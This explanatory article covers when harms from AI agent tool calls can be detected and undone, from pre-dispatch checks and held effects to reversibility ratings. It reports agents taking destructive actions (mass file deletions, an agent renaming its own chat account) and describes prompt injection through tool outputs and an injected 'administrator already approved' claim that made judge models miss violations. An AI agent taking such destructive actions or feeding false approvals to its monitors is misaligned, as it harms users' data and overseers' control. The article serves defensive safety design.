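# Which AI agent actions can only be judged safe after they are executed

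## What an agent action is and where it can be checked

While rebuilding a test environment, an AI coding agent deleted about 48,000 live files in under two minutes and left the project's file history unrecoverable, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* (September 2026).

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out what the model proposes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) defines it as a model plus a *harness*, the surrounding program that assembles the text the model reads, calls tools, tracks state and schedules checks. An *action*, or tool call, is one operation that the agent asks software to perform, such as a shell command, a database update or a payment. Whoever runs an agent has to decide when a person or program will check each kind of action while it can still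 be stopped. Some actions can be judged from the request alone, but others show their harm only when they run, through what they return, their side effects, or how other people and systems respond.

### One action, from proposal to next step

A customer who has moved house might ask a shop's AI agent to send an order to the new address. This is ordinary work for an agent; *TAU-bench Retail*, a test of customer-service agents, includes address-change tasks.

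The model outputs structured text that names a tool and fills in its arguments. For example, OneStock's *edit_order_delivery_address*, a tool in a commercial order system, requires an order number and accepts the lines of the new address as optional fields. The order has not changed at this point, because the text is only a request that the harness can ignore. AG-UI's *tool calls*, part of the documentation for a protocol that links agents to applications, describes the same division: the agent proposes an action, and the application decides whether to carry it out.

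The harness now blocks the request, refers it to a person, or passes it on. It often passes requests on through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. A client inside the harness sends the tool's name and arguments to a server, which returns a result with a flag for errors (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026). The tool's own code, behind the server, turns the request into something the receiving system accepts, such as a database command.

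The receiving system is the shop's order database and everything attached to it, so a request to change an address may do more than store the new one. According to *Order shipping address updates will start to recalculate tax*, a notice to developers on the e-commerce platform Shopify, an address change on an entirely unfulfilled order would also recalculate the tax from August 31, 2026, and apps that subscribe to order edits would get a notification. Developers could keep sending the same request, but it would change more on August 31 than it did on August 30. If the shop has already shipped part of the order, the tax stays as it was. The recalculation is a *hidden effect*, a change that an action causes but that does not appear in the request. This one is benign (Shopify treats it as a bug fix), but a harness that reads only the request cannot distinguish a benign hidden effect from a bad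 one.

The result then travels back through the server and the harness to the model, which picks its next step, such as telling the customer that the change went through or booking a courier. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, point out that everything on this path can work correctly without anyone having a list of what changed. The agent writes a well-formed request, the tool dispatches it, the database reports success, and the next task starts. The success message is good evidence that the operation ran, but rather weak evidence about anything else.

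### Five places for a check

An action can first be checked before dispatch, while the request is still text in the harness. A *precondition check* tests the request and the current state, then allows or blocks the action. OneStock's tool works only while the items in an order remain editable, so a harness can look up the order first and refuse the change if the warehouse has already packed the parcel. Such checks can be crude. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent, includes an example of a short script that reads each proposed delete command and blocks it if it contains "rm -rf", the Unix instruction to delete a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation.

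Many harnesses also pause here for human consent. An *approval point* is a place where the agent must stop until a person or a separate system agrees. The Model Context Protocol recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call. A person can also approve a finished change before it becomes permanent, and will usually have more information by then.

Another way to check an action is with a *dry run*, which reports what the action would do without doing it to the real system. For the address change, a dry run might price the order for the new destination and show four dollars of extra tax, while the stored order keeps its old address. A dry run can reveal effects that aren't apparent from the request, but only if it reproduces them.

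The third place an action can be checked is between execution and commit. *Commit* is the moment an effect becomes permanent or visible to others. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for holding back agents' effects, adds that the harness can no longer reverse a committed effect automatically. Before commit, the effect is a *held effect*, which the system has produced or prepared but someone can still inspect and discard. IBM documents an order system that handles address changes this way. The software verifies the new address, checks that the product is available, and records the edit in a "pending changes" mode. Committing the edit is a separate step, subject to the order's status and the shop's rules. Cordon's system does something similar for agents generally. File edits go into a private copy of the workspace that only the agent can see, and outgoing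 messages wait in an outbox.

*Rollback* means returning a system to a recorded earlier state. Discarding the pending address is an easy rollback. Restoring last night's copy of the order database is also a rollback, but it erases every order placed since then. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) describes the same problem with single files, where restoring the saved version can erase a colleague's later work.

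The next point for a check is after the action runs but before the harness releases the result. *Suppression* means withholding that result from the agent, the user or later steps. For example, if the agent looks up the order and the reply contains another customer's address and phone number, the harness can drop the reply before the model reads it, so the model cannot copy it into an email. The Model Context Protocol (2025) recommends that clients validate results before passing them to the model, which is the natural point to suppress them.

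Suppressing the confirmation changes nothing in the receiving system. If the new address was wrong, the parcel is still on its way to the wrong house. Suppression can also add a problem, because an agent that sees no confirmation may send the request again. Repeating an address change is harmless, but Zhang and colleagues raise the case of a payment whose response gets lost, where a retry can pay twice.

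The last place to check an action is after commit. *Readback* means querying a system after an action to learn its current state. Shopify advises apps that depend on tax or totals to fetch the order again after changing the address. But a readback covers only the data queried. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, re-reading an invoice confirms the agent's requested change but misses a notification that the database wrote to another table.

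If a readback reveals damage, the only remedy left is often *compensation*, a new action that offsets a committed one. The standard example is a refund after a payment. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which covers agents that operate graphical interfaces, gives the example of a cancellation message sent after an erroneous notification. Compensation does not erase the original event, so a customer who receives the cancellation has still read the erroneous notification.

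Many agent frameworks save checkpoints, copies of the agent's working state, and can return to them after a failure. *Atomix* (2026), a proposal for transactional tool use, notes that this restores the agent's memory but does not undo an email, a booking or an update to a remote system. In one run that Wang and colleagues analyze, an agent in a simulated company renamed the chat account it was logged in with. The old name was never restored, and resetting the agent would not have restored it.

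Chen and colleagues observe that, in existing defenses, checks early in this path can block an effect before it does damage, while later checks can examine more of what happened but may come too late to prevent irreversible effects.

### After execution need not mean after commit

That trade-off is much worse when running an action also makes it permanent. It often does, but the two steps can be separated, as Zhang and colleagues show using an invoice.

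An application approves changing invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid" and nothing else. EffectMatch, the runtime that Zhang and colleagues built, executes the database command inside a transaction and keeps that transaction open. A transaction is a group of changes that a database makes permanent all together or not at all. The command returns success, but this database has a trigger, a rule that fires automatically on certain updates, and the trigger has also inserted a notification that the application never approved. EffectMatch collects the records of both writes, compares them with the approved change, finds the extra write, and rolls both back. Both writes ran in the real database, but the stored invoice is still pending and the notifications table is still empty.

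*Agentic Transaction* (2026) extends the idea to a whole task. The system commits a sequence of steps only if the sequence meets the task's conditions and breaks none of the rules that must always hold. Otherwise, the system rolls back the intermediate effects or compensates for them.

When an action commits depends more on the receiving system and the harness than on the action itself. If a shop writes each new address straight into its live order table, the change commits as soon as it executes, so any check after execution also comes after the commit. IBM's pending mode puts an interval between execution and commit. "We check the output" can describe either arrangement, so anyone reviewing an agent's safeguards should ask, for each tool, what is still provisional when the tool returns.

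Holding an action for review also doesn't reveal all of its effects. A reviewer can read an email held in an outbox, but can't know how the recipient will take it or what software at the other end will do with it until it is sent, and by then it can't be taken back.

An effect is *irreversible* if neither the agent nor its operator can undo or adequately offset it. A committed effect may still be reversible. The shop's new address is committed when the database saves it, but it can be corrected until the van leaves.

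### When the harm shows, and whether anyone can undo it

When anyone could know that an action is harmful is a separate question from whether anyone can undo it, but people tend to merge the two when they sort actions into safe and dangerous ones. The accidents people remember encourage this, because in those cases the harm was recognized too late and could not be undone. Waghmare and Sufi rate tools by how far their effects can be restored or offset, and they keep that rating separate from how severe the harm is and whether the agent had permission. When the harm can be known is separate from all three.

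In the grid below, harm shows early if someone who has the request and can query the current state could recognize it before dispatch. It shows late if the fact that determines whether the action is harmful becomes available only when the action runs. All four combinations occur in ordinary work.

| | Someone can undo it | Nobody can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm shows early** | Changing a delivery address to one whose postal code belongs to another city, with the parcel still in the warehouse | Emailing a list of customers' phone numbers to an outside address |
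| **Harm shows late** | Running a clean-up script on a private spreadsheet, with a saved copy at hand, that merges two customers of the same name | Changing a delivery address in a shop whose software automatically sends the new address to every contact on the order, including the person the customer moved away from |

A simple check catches the wrong postal code, and if the check misses it, a second edit repairs it. The request to send the phone numbers contains both the recipient and the attachment, which is all the evidence needed to check it before dispatch. A disclosure needs to be caught at that point because a backup cannot undo it.

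In the spreadsheet example, by contrast, nobody could tell from the command that the script would confuse two people, but the owner can run it, look at the rows and restore the old copy. This example belongs in the left-hand column because a copy was saved. A law professor's lecture notes, which an agent deleted during a page-numbering job, were restored from Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. The edit of a Swedish television season was not recovered, because the backup system had failed. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* adds that the broadcaster blames "the human factor" and not AI. Which column an action belongs in also depends on how far its effect has spread. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends judging an undo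 by its consequences, since reverting a local file, for example, does not retract a release.

The automatic message is the hard case. A check before dispatch finds a valid address, an editable order and a genuine customer request, so it allows the action. The check doesn't reveal the message, and by the time a readback does, the message is already in someone's inbox and it is too late for a remedy. A rule about the tool would not help much either, since the same tool produced the easy case in the opposite corner of the grid.

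When an action's harm would otherwise show only after it is too late to stop, the options are to learn of the harm earlier or to delay the commit. A rehearsal, or a look at the shop's notification settings, can reveal the harm while blocking still works. Holding the outgoing message in an outbox lets somebody see the harm and discard the message before it is sent. Neither approach helps much when the harm lies in how outsiders respond, because they respond only to what has reached them. Somebody then has to decide whether to run the action at all, and how many people it should reach the first time, without knowing how they will respond.

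## Finding the harms that a request does not show

A developer can test whether a request reveals its harm by imagining two runs of the action that are as alike as possible, except that only one does damage. The next step is to identify what differs between them and where that difference could have been looked up in time. If an agent refunds $50 in the harmless run and $5,000 in the harmful one, the requests differ, so a check that reads requests is enough. If both requests are for $50 but one customer has already received that refund, the difference is in the payment records, so the check has to query those. If the runs match in everything anyone could read before dispatch, no check at that point can tell them apart.

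The difference can stay out of sight for several reasons, and a single action may have more than one of them.

### Why the harm shows late

A request may not show a harm because the system that receives it can have hidden effects. Zhang and colleagues tested this with commands for three database tasks, one of which imports 200 customers. Without changing the commands, they planted triggers in the database that changed an unrelated table, dropped a requested row or altered a value. They also wrote a rule that read each command to check which tables it would write to. The rule stopped all nine runs in which the command itself included the unapproved write, but it let through all 27 runs in which a trigger did the damage, because nothing in those commands was wrong.

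Harm can also come from the data that an action returns. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that opens application logs to diagnose an outage. The logs happen to contain an API key, a secret string that gives software access to a service. The request would look the same if the logs contained no key, because it specifies only where to read. This is one of the milder cases, since reading a log usually changes nothing and the key does harm only if it is passed on.

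A check can also be correct when it runs but out of date by the time the action is executed. Suppose an application approves the payment of an invoice, and then somebody puts the vendor on a blocklist. The payment request has not changed, but nobody would approve it now. Zhang and colleagues reproduced the problem by granting an extra database permission after their runtime had inspected the environment but before it committed a change. In all 20 runs that relied on the earlier inspection, the runtime committed the change even though conditions no longer met its own requirements. In the 20 runs that inspected again, it refused. Human approval tends to lengthen the delay between the check and the action, since a person may answer an hour after being asked.

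Some steps are harmless individually but harmful in combination. The agent in the outage example also summarizes the failures, writes a note and prepares a Slack message for the engineers on call. These are all normal parts of the job, but together they can move the key, or something derived from it, from the logs into a chat channel. Guards that check one call at a time have trouble detecting this. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a guard that inspects every proposed tool call before it runs, and its error analysis lists workflows that are risky only in combination as an area where detection still needs to improve. Similarly, a limit of $1,000 per transfer allows ten transfers of $900, which total $9,000.

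A sequence of actions can also do harm by leaving out a necessary one. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) observes that guard models, which monitor agents for unsafe behavior, mostly check whether the agent is performing a forbidden action. An agent that takes a customer's payment and never places the order has performed no forbidden action, so this check would miss the harm.

Finally, the harm may depend on what third parties do. An agent might cancel a hotel room because another hotel advertises a cheaper one. The cancellation is harmless if the second hotel confirms the booking, but it leaves the traveler without a room if that hotel is full and someone else has taken the first room. The agent can avoid this problem by booking the new room before it cancels the old one. Reordering the steps doesn't help when the harm depends on how someone reacts to an email, because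 the agent has to send the email before it can see the reaction.

### When two runs look the same beforehand

Chen and colleagues give the imagined pair of runs a formal version. Let H be the history of a task: everything the agent has observed, decided, called, received and changed. A checking mechanism M sees only part of that history, written π_M(H). Now take a history H that leads to a violation and a valid history H′, and suppose that

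π_M(H) = π_M(H′).

In that case M cannot reliably decide whether the effect should commit. Its verdict depends only on what it receives, which is the same in the safe run and the harmful one, so it must treat both alike. Randomizing the verdict does not help, because a check that admits the safe run 30 percent of the time also admits the harmful run 30 percent of the time.

This argument holds however capable M is, whether M is a ten-line script, a tired employee approving requests, or a model far better than any that exists now.

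Zhang and colleagues tested the argument with 38 pairs of runs from STATE-Bench, a public set of shopping, customer-support and travel tasks. Each pair had a clean run and a run with a hidden harmful effect, with identical information available before execution. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, judged the 38 pre-execution descriptions in one batch without tools. It allowed 8 actions, refused 6 and referred 24 to somebody else. Refusing and referring both keep an action from running, so the model stopped 30 of the 38.

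Each of the 38 descriptions fit both a safe run and a harmful run. The model admitted 8 descriptions, which let through 8 harmful runs along with 8 safe ones, and stopped the other 30, which blocked 30 safe runs along with 30 harmful ones. If a check based only on the descriptions admits x of the safe runs, it can stop at most 38 − x of the harmful ones, so a more permissive model would have admitted more safe runs but stopped fewer harmful ones. A check of the effects after execution admitted every safe run and stopped every harmful one.

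Because Zhang and colleagues constructed the pairs to have matching descriptions, the test proves that the limit exists but doesn't measure how often a real request shares its description with a harmful one. It is also a poor guide to the model's judgment. We can't say whether admitting 8 is better or worse than admitting 20 without knowing how bad a missed harm is compared with a blocked task. Nor would referring the 24 cases to a person help if that person received only the same description, since they couldn't tell the harmless request from the harmful one either.

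In most real cases, harmful and harmless runs probably look similar but not identical. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) covers these cases too. The information available before commit determines the best possible trade-off between blocking safe actions and missing harmful ones. No rule, combination of rules or wrapper around them can beat that trade-off using the same information. When harmful and safe runs look identical before commit, the trade-off is as bad as it can be, and a check that misses at most 5 percent of the harmful runs has to block at least 95 percent of the safe ones. Adding information never makes the best trade-off worse, but it doesn't always improve it.

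### What a check can predict and what a monitor can prevent

A check can fail because it cannot observe the events that matter, or because it can observe them but lacks the computing power to draw the right conclusion. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006), in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, point out that people often conflate these two failures. A mechanism with more computing power may fix the second failure but not the first.

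Computing power becomes a problem when the request contains a program, such as a script that an agent writes and asks to run. Rice's theorem (1953), which *The Two Boundaries* (2026) applies to agents, implies that no analysis tool can determine in general whether a program will violate a policy. The theorem applies when the programming language is Turing-complete, meaning that it can express any computation, as Python and JavaScript can. The policy must also concern what programs do, and must hold for some programs but not for others. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives an example of such a policy: "This agent stays within its refund limit."

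*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) illustrates its proof idea with a script that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards, looking for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden operation only if it finds one. The script is a few lines long and easy to read, but it is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and the conjecture was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. The script could instead run any other search, or simulate another program and perform the forbidden operation if that program ever stops. A checker that certified every safe script and no unsafe one could therefore recognize every program that runs forever, which Alan Turing's work on the halting problem rules out.

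Watching a script run will eventually expose a forbidden operation if there is one, but even a million steps without one don't prove that the next step is safe. Pérez-Acle stresses that the gatekeeper in this setting knows the rule, can read all of the code and has unlimited time. The obstacle is therefore computation rather than missing information, which makes this a different problem from the 38 pairs.

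In practice, a harness puts a time limit on scripts, so the question can be answered by running the script in a sandbox, an isolated environment, until the time is up. A checker that reads the code can't always get the same answer sooner. A script could run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any verdict that arrives well before the limit would be wrong. Pérez-Acle proves that a check that is always right takes about as long, in the worst case, as running the script. A faster check has to leave some scripts unjudged or get some of them wrong.

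Reading scripts before running them is still useful. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the obstruction comes from adversarial programs, not typical ones. Hamlen and colleagues explain that the usual solution is to enforce a stricter rule that a check can decide. If the rule is that a program must eventually finish, the check can accept only programs that finish within 100 steps, though this rejects some programs that would finish later. Rice's theorem also has little bearing on most tool calls. A request to change a delivery address is a form with a few fields, so reading it doesn't require solving the halting problem.

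A monitor that watches a program while it runs has an easier job, because it only has to recognize a bad step when that step is about to happen. It can see the steps so far and the next one, and it can stop the program, but it has no information about the steps after that. Schneider (2000) showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* that such monitors can therefore enforce only what computer scientists call safety properties. These are rules that some bad thing never happens, where a finite series of steps is enough to show that the rule has been broken.

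One of Schneider's examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. To enforce it, the monitor only needs to remember whether the program has read a file yet. The same rule would stop the Slack message in the outage example, but it would also stop every harmless message that follows a file read. Schneider warns that the rule works only if whoever writes it has identified every way the program can send a message, and some of those ways may be obscure.

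Such a monitor cannot guarantee that a paying customer will receive the service. After the payment, it can block everything the seller does except providing the service, but the seller can then choose not to act, which is again the problem of the missing good request. Ray reaches the same conclusion for checks on agents, using the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. Once the payment commits, the check can't take it back. If the check blocks the payment, it also blocks payments that would have been confirmed.

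Hamlen and colleagues found that Schneider's class of rules includes some that a monitor can't enforce, because it may detect a violation too late to correct it. In their example, a service lends a resource to one program at a time. A program declares that it has finished, the service passes the resource on, and then the first program uses it again. The monitor detects the violation at that moment, but two programs now hold the resource and the service can't revoke it from either. The monitor would have had to block the first program's declaration, which looked the same as a true one when the program made it.

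Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2013), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, added a distinction that fits agents very well. Some events are controllable, which means that the monitor can prevent them. Others are only observable: the monitor sees them happen and can do nothing about them. The standard example is the ticking of a clock. Basin and colleagues compare two rules that both involve a delay of three time units:

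- After a failure, nobody may log in for three time units. A monitor can enforce this. It can't prevent the failure, but it can refuse the login.
- Every request must lead to a delivery within three time units. A monitor can't enforce this, because the event that breaks the rule is the next tick of the clock.

Two of the causes of late harm differ in whether the harness can still stop the damage. The harness can't prevent a vendor from being blocklisted, but there is no damage until a payment follows, and the harness can refuse that payment. If a supplier goes silent after being paid, the harness has no step left to refuse by the time it detects the problem.

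### How much more context helps

An obvious reply to the information limit is to give the check more information, such as the trigger definitions, the history of the task and the source of each instruction. The two histories in Chen and colleagues' argument are indistinguishable only to a particular mechanism, and one with more information might distinguish them.

Ray has good evidence for this reply. He took the final call from each of 123 task plans in AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, and made two versions of it. The action and the text of the instruction were byte-for-byte identical, but the instruction came from the user in one version and from a tool's output, a common route for attackers to inject instructions, in the other. A judge that sees only the action can do no better than chance. When Ray also told the judge where the instruction came from, a 7-billion-parameter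 model rated the unauthorized version as riskier in about 97 percent of pairs, counting ties as half. A 3-billion-parameter model managed 56 percent, and a half-billion-parameter model stayed at chance. Context therefore made most pairs distinguishable, but only for a judge that could use it. The test measures only this ability, not how safe the judge would be in deployment.

How well the reply works depends on why the harm shows late. It works best for steps that are harmless alone but harmful together, because the harness can check each new step against a record of the earlier ones. A daily cap on transfers to any one recipient, another of Ray's examples, needs a running total for each recipient and a trusted clock. Following a secret through a summary is harder. Chen and colleagues note that a summary can derive from a secret without containing it word for word. A search for the secret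 may therefore find nothing, so the harness has to record which results went into which texts.

More context can help reveal hidden effects, if somebody can get it. A company that runs its own database can list the triggers and include the list in the check's input. The customer of a remote service usually can't see what happens behind the interface, and the service may behave differently next month. A trigger can also call a program, and Rice's theorem again limits what reading that program in advance can reveal.

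A check can also miss a harm because the state changes afterward, even if the check had all the context it needed when it ran. The harness can repeat the check immediately before commit, or lock the relevant records so that nobody changes them in the meantime. Locks work in a database that the operator controls, but an agent can't lock a supplier's stock or a customer's bank account while it waits for approval.

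Harms in returned data are hard to find by checking the request more carefully. A label such as "confidential" on a file is useful, but the only way to tell whether a log contains a key is to run the read and check the contents. The harness can still suppress the result, but that check happens after execution.

The reply mostly fails when applied to how outsiders will react. A company that has sent fifty similar mailings can estimate how many people will complain about the next one, and that estimate may be good enough to decide whether to send it. But the company still can't tell which customer will forward the message to a journalist.

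More context can also make a check worse if an attacker can write some of it. In another of Ray's experiments, the instructions given to the judges included a short claim that an administrator had already approved the action. With the blocking threshold unchanged, 8 of 11 judge models missed more violations than they did without the claim, by 20 to 60 percentage points. A check should therefore give less weight to context from the agent, or from a web page the agent has read, than to context the harness fetched itself.

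### Sorting harms by where the evidence is

It makes more sense to sort harms than actions, because one action can do harm in several ways and the evidence for each may be in a different place. Take an agent that pays a vendor's invoice:

| Where the evidence is | What would make the payment harmful | What a check needs |
|---|---|---|
| In the request | The amount is above the agent's limit for a single payment | The request and the limit |
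| In the request plus the current state | The vendor is on the blocklist, or earlier payments have used up the day's cap | A query just before the payment goes out |
| In the effects that the action produces | A trigger changes a record that nobody approved changing | A record of every change the action made |
| Only in the world's response | The vendor keeps the money and never ships the goods | Time, and news from outside |

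A harm belongs in the first row of the table where somebody could tell the two imagined runs apart using the access that the check really has. If the blocklist is in a system that the harness can't query, then the blocklisting isn't in the second row for this harm, regardless of what the architecture diagram shows.

People are most likely to go wrong in separating the harms that can be found from the current state from those that appear only in the effects an action produces. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that uses the current state and the proposed call to compute the state that would follow, and blocks the call if that state breaks a rule. This can catch harms that the request alone does not show, such as a payment that would push the day's total over the cap. But the monitor relies on its own description of what each tool does.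 If that description leaves out something the payment triggers, the computed state will leave it out too, and the monitor may allow a payment that breaks a rule.

A harm can move from the third row to the second when somebody learns more about the receiving system. Once the operator lists the invoice table's triggers in the monitor's description, the unapproved change becomes predictable and belongs in the second row. It moves back to the third if an administrator adds a trigger without telling anyone. Until somebody has checked the system for hidden effects, it is safer to assume that it has them and leave the harm in the third row.

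## Rating whether an action can be undone

When an action's harm shows only after it runs, the risk depends largely on what someone could do about the harm. It is better to work this out before giving an agent the tool than after an accident.

### Five classes

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes:

| Class | Name | What recovery takes |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing outside the agent |
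| R1 | Restorable | Writing back a saved earlier state |
| R2 | Compensable | A known further action that reaches an acceptable equivalent, at a limited cost that someone can work out in advance |
| R3 | Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort (the class also covers changes to access, credentials, availability and physical state) |
| R4 | Irreversible | Nothing works, as with a disclosure or the destruction of the only copy |

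A call that changes something belongs in R1 only if it meets three requirements:

- Somebody has recorded the earlier state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the call.
- The actor whose call it is already has the authority to write that state back, without another person's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Even if an audit log records a customer's old credit limit, the agent may not have permission to restore it, and a shop may still act on the new limit.

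To rate a call, the rater lists every change it would make if it worked exactly as requested, then classifies each one. Disclosure should come first, because content that a call deliberately delivers to an outsider is R4 even if the agent can delete the message later. The rater checks any other change against the three requirements. A change that fails one of them is R2 if a further action would leave things acceptable with a known downside, or R3 if no such action exists but a person or an outside process could still recover the earlier state. The worst change sets the class of the whole call, so a command that edits a private file and emails it to a client is R4. A call that nobody has rated is also R4, unless a trusted source describes what it does.

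*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses four classes that mostly match these, but it counts a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. The right rating depends on the email. A correction is enough if the agent got a meeting time wrong and nobody has left for the meeting yet, but it doesn't help if the email leaked a list of phone numbers. A harness often has to apply one rating to every email the tool might send, so R4 is the safer default.

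A rater can list only the changes they know about, so hidden effects may be left out. Waghmare and Sufi also rate a call that sets off an incidental notification by how recoverable the underlying change is, which makes some hidden effects easy to miss. The address change that notifies every contact on the order could then keep a low class, even though the notification causes all the harm. They acknowledge that the boundary between intended disclosure and incidental notification needs clearer guidance. Until there is some, it would be safer to treat the notification as a separate change, which makes that call R4.

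### A worked example with six actions

Five of the actions below come from tools for Git, which keeps a history of changes to a set of files, and SQLite, a small database. Waghmare and Sufi assigned the classes for these five. A programmer using Git first "stages" changes, which means selecting them for the next version, and then "commits" them, which means saving that version to the history. A version saved on one computer is neither permanent nor visible to others.

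| Action | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Show the staged changes | R0 | Reading them changes nothing |
| Save the staged changes to the local history | R1 | Git keeps the previous version, and the agent can step back to it |
| Create a database table | R2 | The agent can delete the table, but a small internal table may stay behind |
| Clear the staging area | R3 | If the staged version of a file differed from the one in the folder, staging the file again picks up the wrong version |
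| Run an update on the database | R4 | The tool makes the change permanent before it returns, so there is no open transaction left to roll back |
| Edit a text file | R0, R1 or R4 | The class depends on the arguments and on whether a saved copy exists |

The file-editing tool can return a preview instead of making the edit. A preview is rated R0, and in both of Waghmare and Sufi's test previews the file remained byte-for-byte identical. A real edit to a private file is rated R1 if the harness confirms, before the call runs, that it has saved a copy. If the copy fails, the call goes back to R4 and the harness blocks the edit.

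The database update would likewise move out of R4 if the harness saved the old values first. A rating applies to a tool together with its arguments and surroundings, so an operator can often improve it by adding a backup, except when the action discloses information.

Waghmare and Sufi recommend that a rule lower a call's class only when the call's arguments match a narrow form known to be harmless, because the absence of an alarming keyword proves little. Even a database command that starts with SELECT, the keyword for reading data, can call a function that does something else. An AI system that proposed R0 for a tool that searches a web page had overlooked an option that writes the results to a file. All 738 automated checks of Waghmare and Sufi's own argument rules passed, but the expected answers came from the same rules, so the checks show only that the software follows them.

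### When the undo command loses something

An R1 rating is a prediction that anyone can test by running the action, undoing it and checking what is left. Waghmare and Sufi ran this test on files, Git, SQLite and browser tabs.

For files, they used four versions of a text, which differed in character set and line endings. An agent's edit went in first, and in some scenarios a colleague's edit followed. They then tried three ways of removing the agent's edit:

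| Recovery method | No later edit | Later edit in another paragraph | Later edit on the same line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole saved file | Worked, 4 of 4 | Erased the colleague's work, 4 of 4 | Erased the colleague's work, 4 of 4 |
| Restore only if nobody has edited the file since | Worked, 4 of 4 | Left the file alone, 4 of 4 | Left the file alone, 4 of 4 |
| Three-way merge | Worked, 4 of 4 | Removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's, 4 of 4 | Left the file alone, 4 of 4 |

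A three-way merge compares the saved original, the agent's version and the current file to try to remove only what the agent added. When the agent's edit and a later one touch the same line, the merge can't separate them, and a person has to decide what to keep. The edits in these tests were always made one after another, so the results don't cover a colleague typing while the restore runs.

The database tests show why checking that the original state has returned isn't enough. An agent created a table, somebody else added a row to it, and the agent undid its action by deleting the table. The database then matched its starting state exactly, so an automatic before-and-after comparison would have reported a perfect recovery, even though the other person's row was gone.

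Waghmare and Sufi ran 16 Git and SQLite scenarios, each with two texts. Git's documented undo for a saved version worked in the ordinary case but failed when a merge was pending, meaning Git was partway through combining two lines of work. In both tests, the undo restored the files, the staging area and the history, but not the markers that record the unfinished merge. So the R1 rating needs a condition. The undo also always removes the latest version from the history, so when a colleague had saved a version after the agent, it removed the colleague's and kept the agent's.

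In the browser tests, the researchers closed a tab with an unsaved draft in it, then reopened it. When the draft was in a plain text box, Chromium (the open-source browser behind Chrome) and Firefox restored the whole text, but Safari restored only an empty box. All three browsers lost a draft in a rich-text editor, the kind with buttons for bold and italics. All three restored the draft if the page saved every keystroke to the browser's local storage. The browsers also differed in version and in how the researchers operated them, so this isn't a clean comparison of Safari with the others, but it does show that "close tab" can't have one class that holds everywhere.

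These are small tests of cases that Waghmare and Sufi picked because they suspected trouble. They show that particular undo commands can fail, but not how often they do in practice.

### Ready-made ratings and tool hints

Waghmare and Sufi have published a registry of ratings for 536 tools from 20 Model Context Protocol servers, which could save operators from rating every tool from scratch. They put 333 of the tools in R0, the category for tools that change nothing. Of the 203 that change something, they rate 115, or 57 percent, as irreversible.

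Many tools also come with descriptions from their suppliers. According to the Model Context Protocol blog (2026), a server can attach four yes-or-no hints to a tool: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it interacts with an open-ended set of outside parties. By default, a client should assume that a tool without hints makes destructive changes, isn't safe to repeat and reaches outside parties.

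None of the hints indicates whether an action can be undone. Sending an email destroys nothing, but the email can't be unsent. Deleting a file counts as safe to repeat because a second deletion does no further harm, but the first has already removed the file.

Waghmare and Sufi used an approximate rule to convert the hints into classes. Tools marked read-only became R0, and any others marked as reaching outsiders became R4. Of the remaining tools, those marked destructive became R3 and the rest R1. No combination of hints produces R2. They found usable hints for 481 tools, and the converted class differed from the registry's for 118 of them. It was higher, and so more cautious, for 85 tools and lower for 33. Ten tools with a read-only hint have an R4 label in the registry.

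The registry's own labels are drafts that its creators wrote with AI assistance, so those 118 differences can't be treated as errors in the hints. Sufi, the only reviewer, rated 148 tools from a sample of 150, approving AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of them. His ratings matched the registry for 75 tools, about half, and were stricter for 67. The sample included all 31 tools labeled R1, and he kept only one of them in that class. The disagreements came partly from different assumptions about who might see a change and who would have to carry out the recovery, which are two of the three requirements for R1. Anyone who adopts the registry should probably check every R1 label before relying on it.

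A server can also give false hints. A tool that deletes files can carry a read-only hint, so the Model Context Protocol requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Another problem is that hints describe each tool by itself. A tool that searches emails may be harmless until the same session includes a tool that can send data out. Waghmare and Sufi tried a rule for this on recorded agent runs. Once a session has read any data, the rule rates a call that could send data out as R4 unless every destination is on an approved list.

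### Searching for a way back before acting

Researchers tried to make agents avoid irreversible actions well before language models could call tools. Much of this work was in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. One approach, relative reachability, penalizes an agent for reducing the set of states it can still reach. A cleaning robot that breaks a vase can never again reach a state in which the vase is whole, so it is penalized even if nobody wrote a rule about vases. *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) describes training agents to estimate how easily they can reverse an action, so that a robot, for instance, avoids damaging its own parts.

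Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, apply a related idea to tool calls. Before an agent changes anything, their program looks for a sequence of other calls that would undo the change, and it blocks the call if it finds none that is good enough. It works from a list, written by hand for each domain, of how each tool's effects can be reversed. Each step of the undo sequence gets a score:

- An exact inverse scores *w*, the list-writer's confidence in the entry, which is at most 1.
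- An undo that works only under some condition scores *w* if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't.
- A compensation scores *w* × (1 − loss), where the loss stands for something like a fee.
- A call that uses up something irreplaceable, or that reaches an outside party, scores 0.

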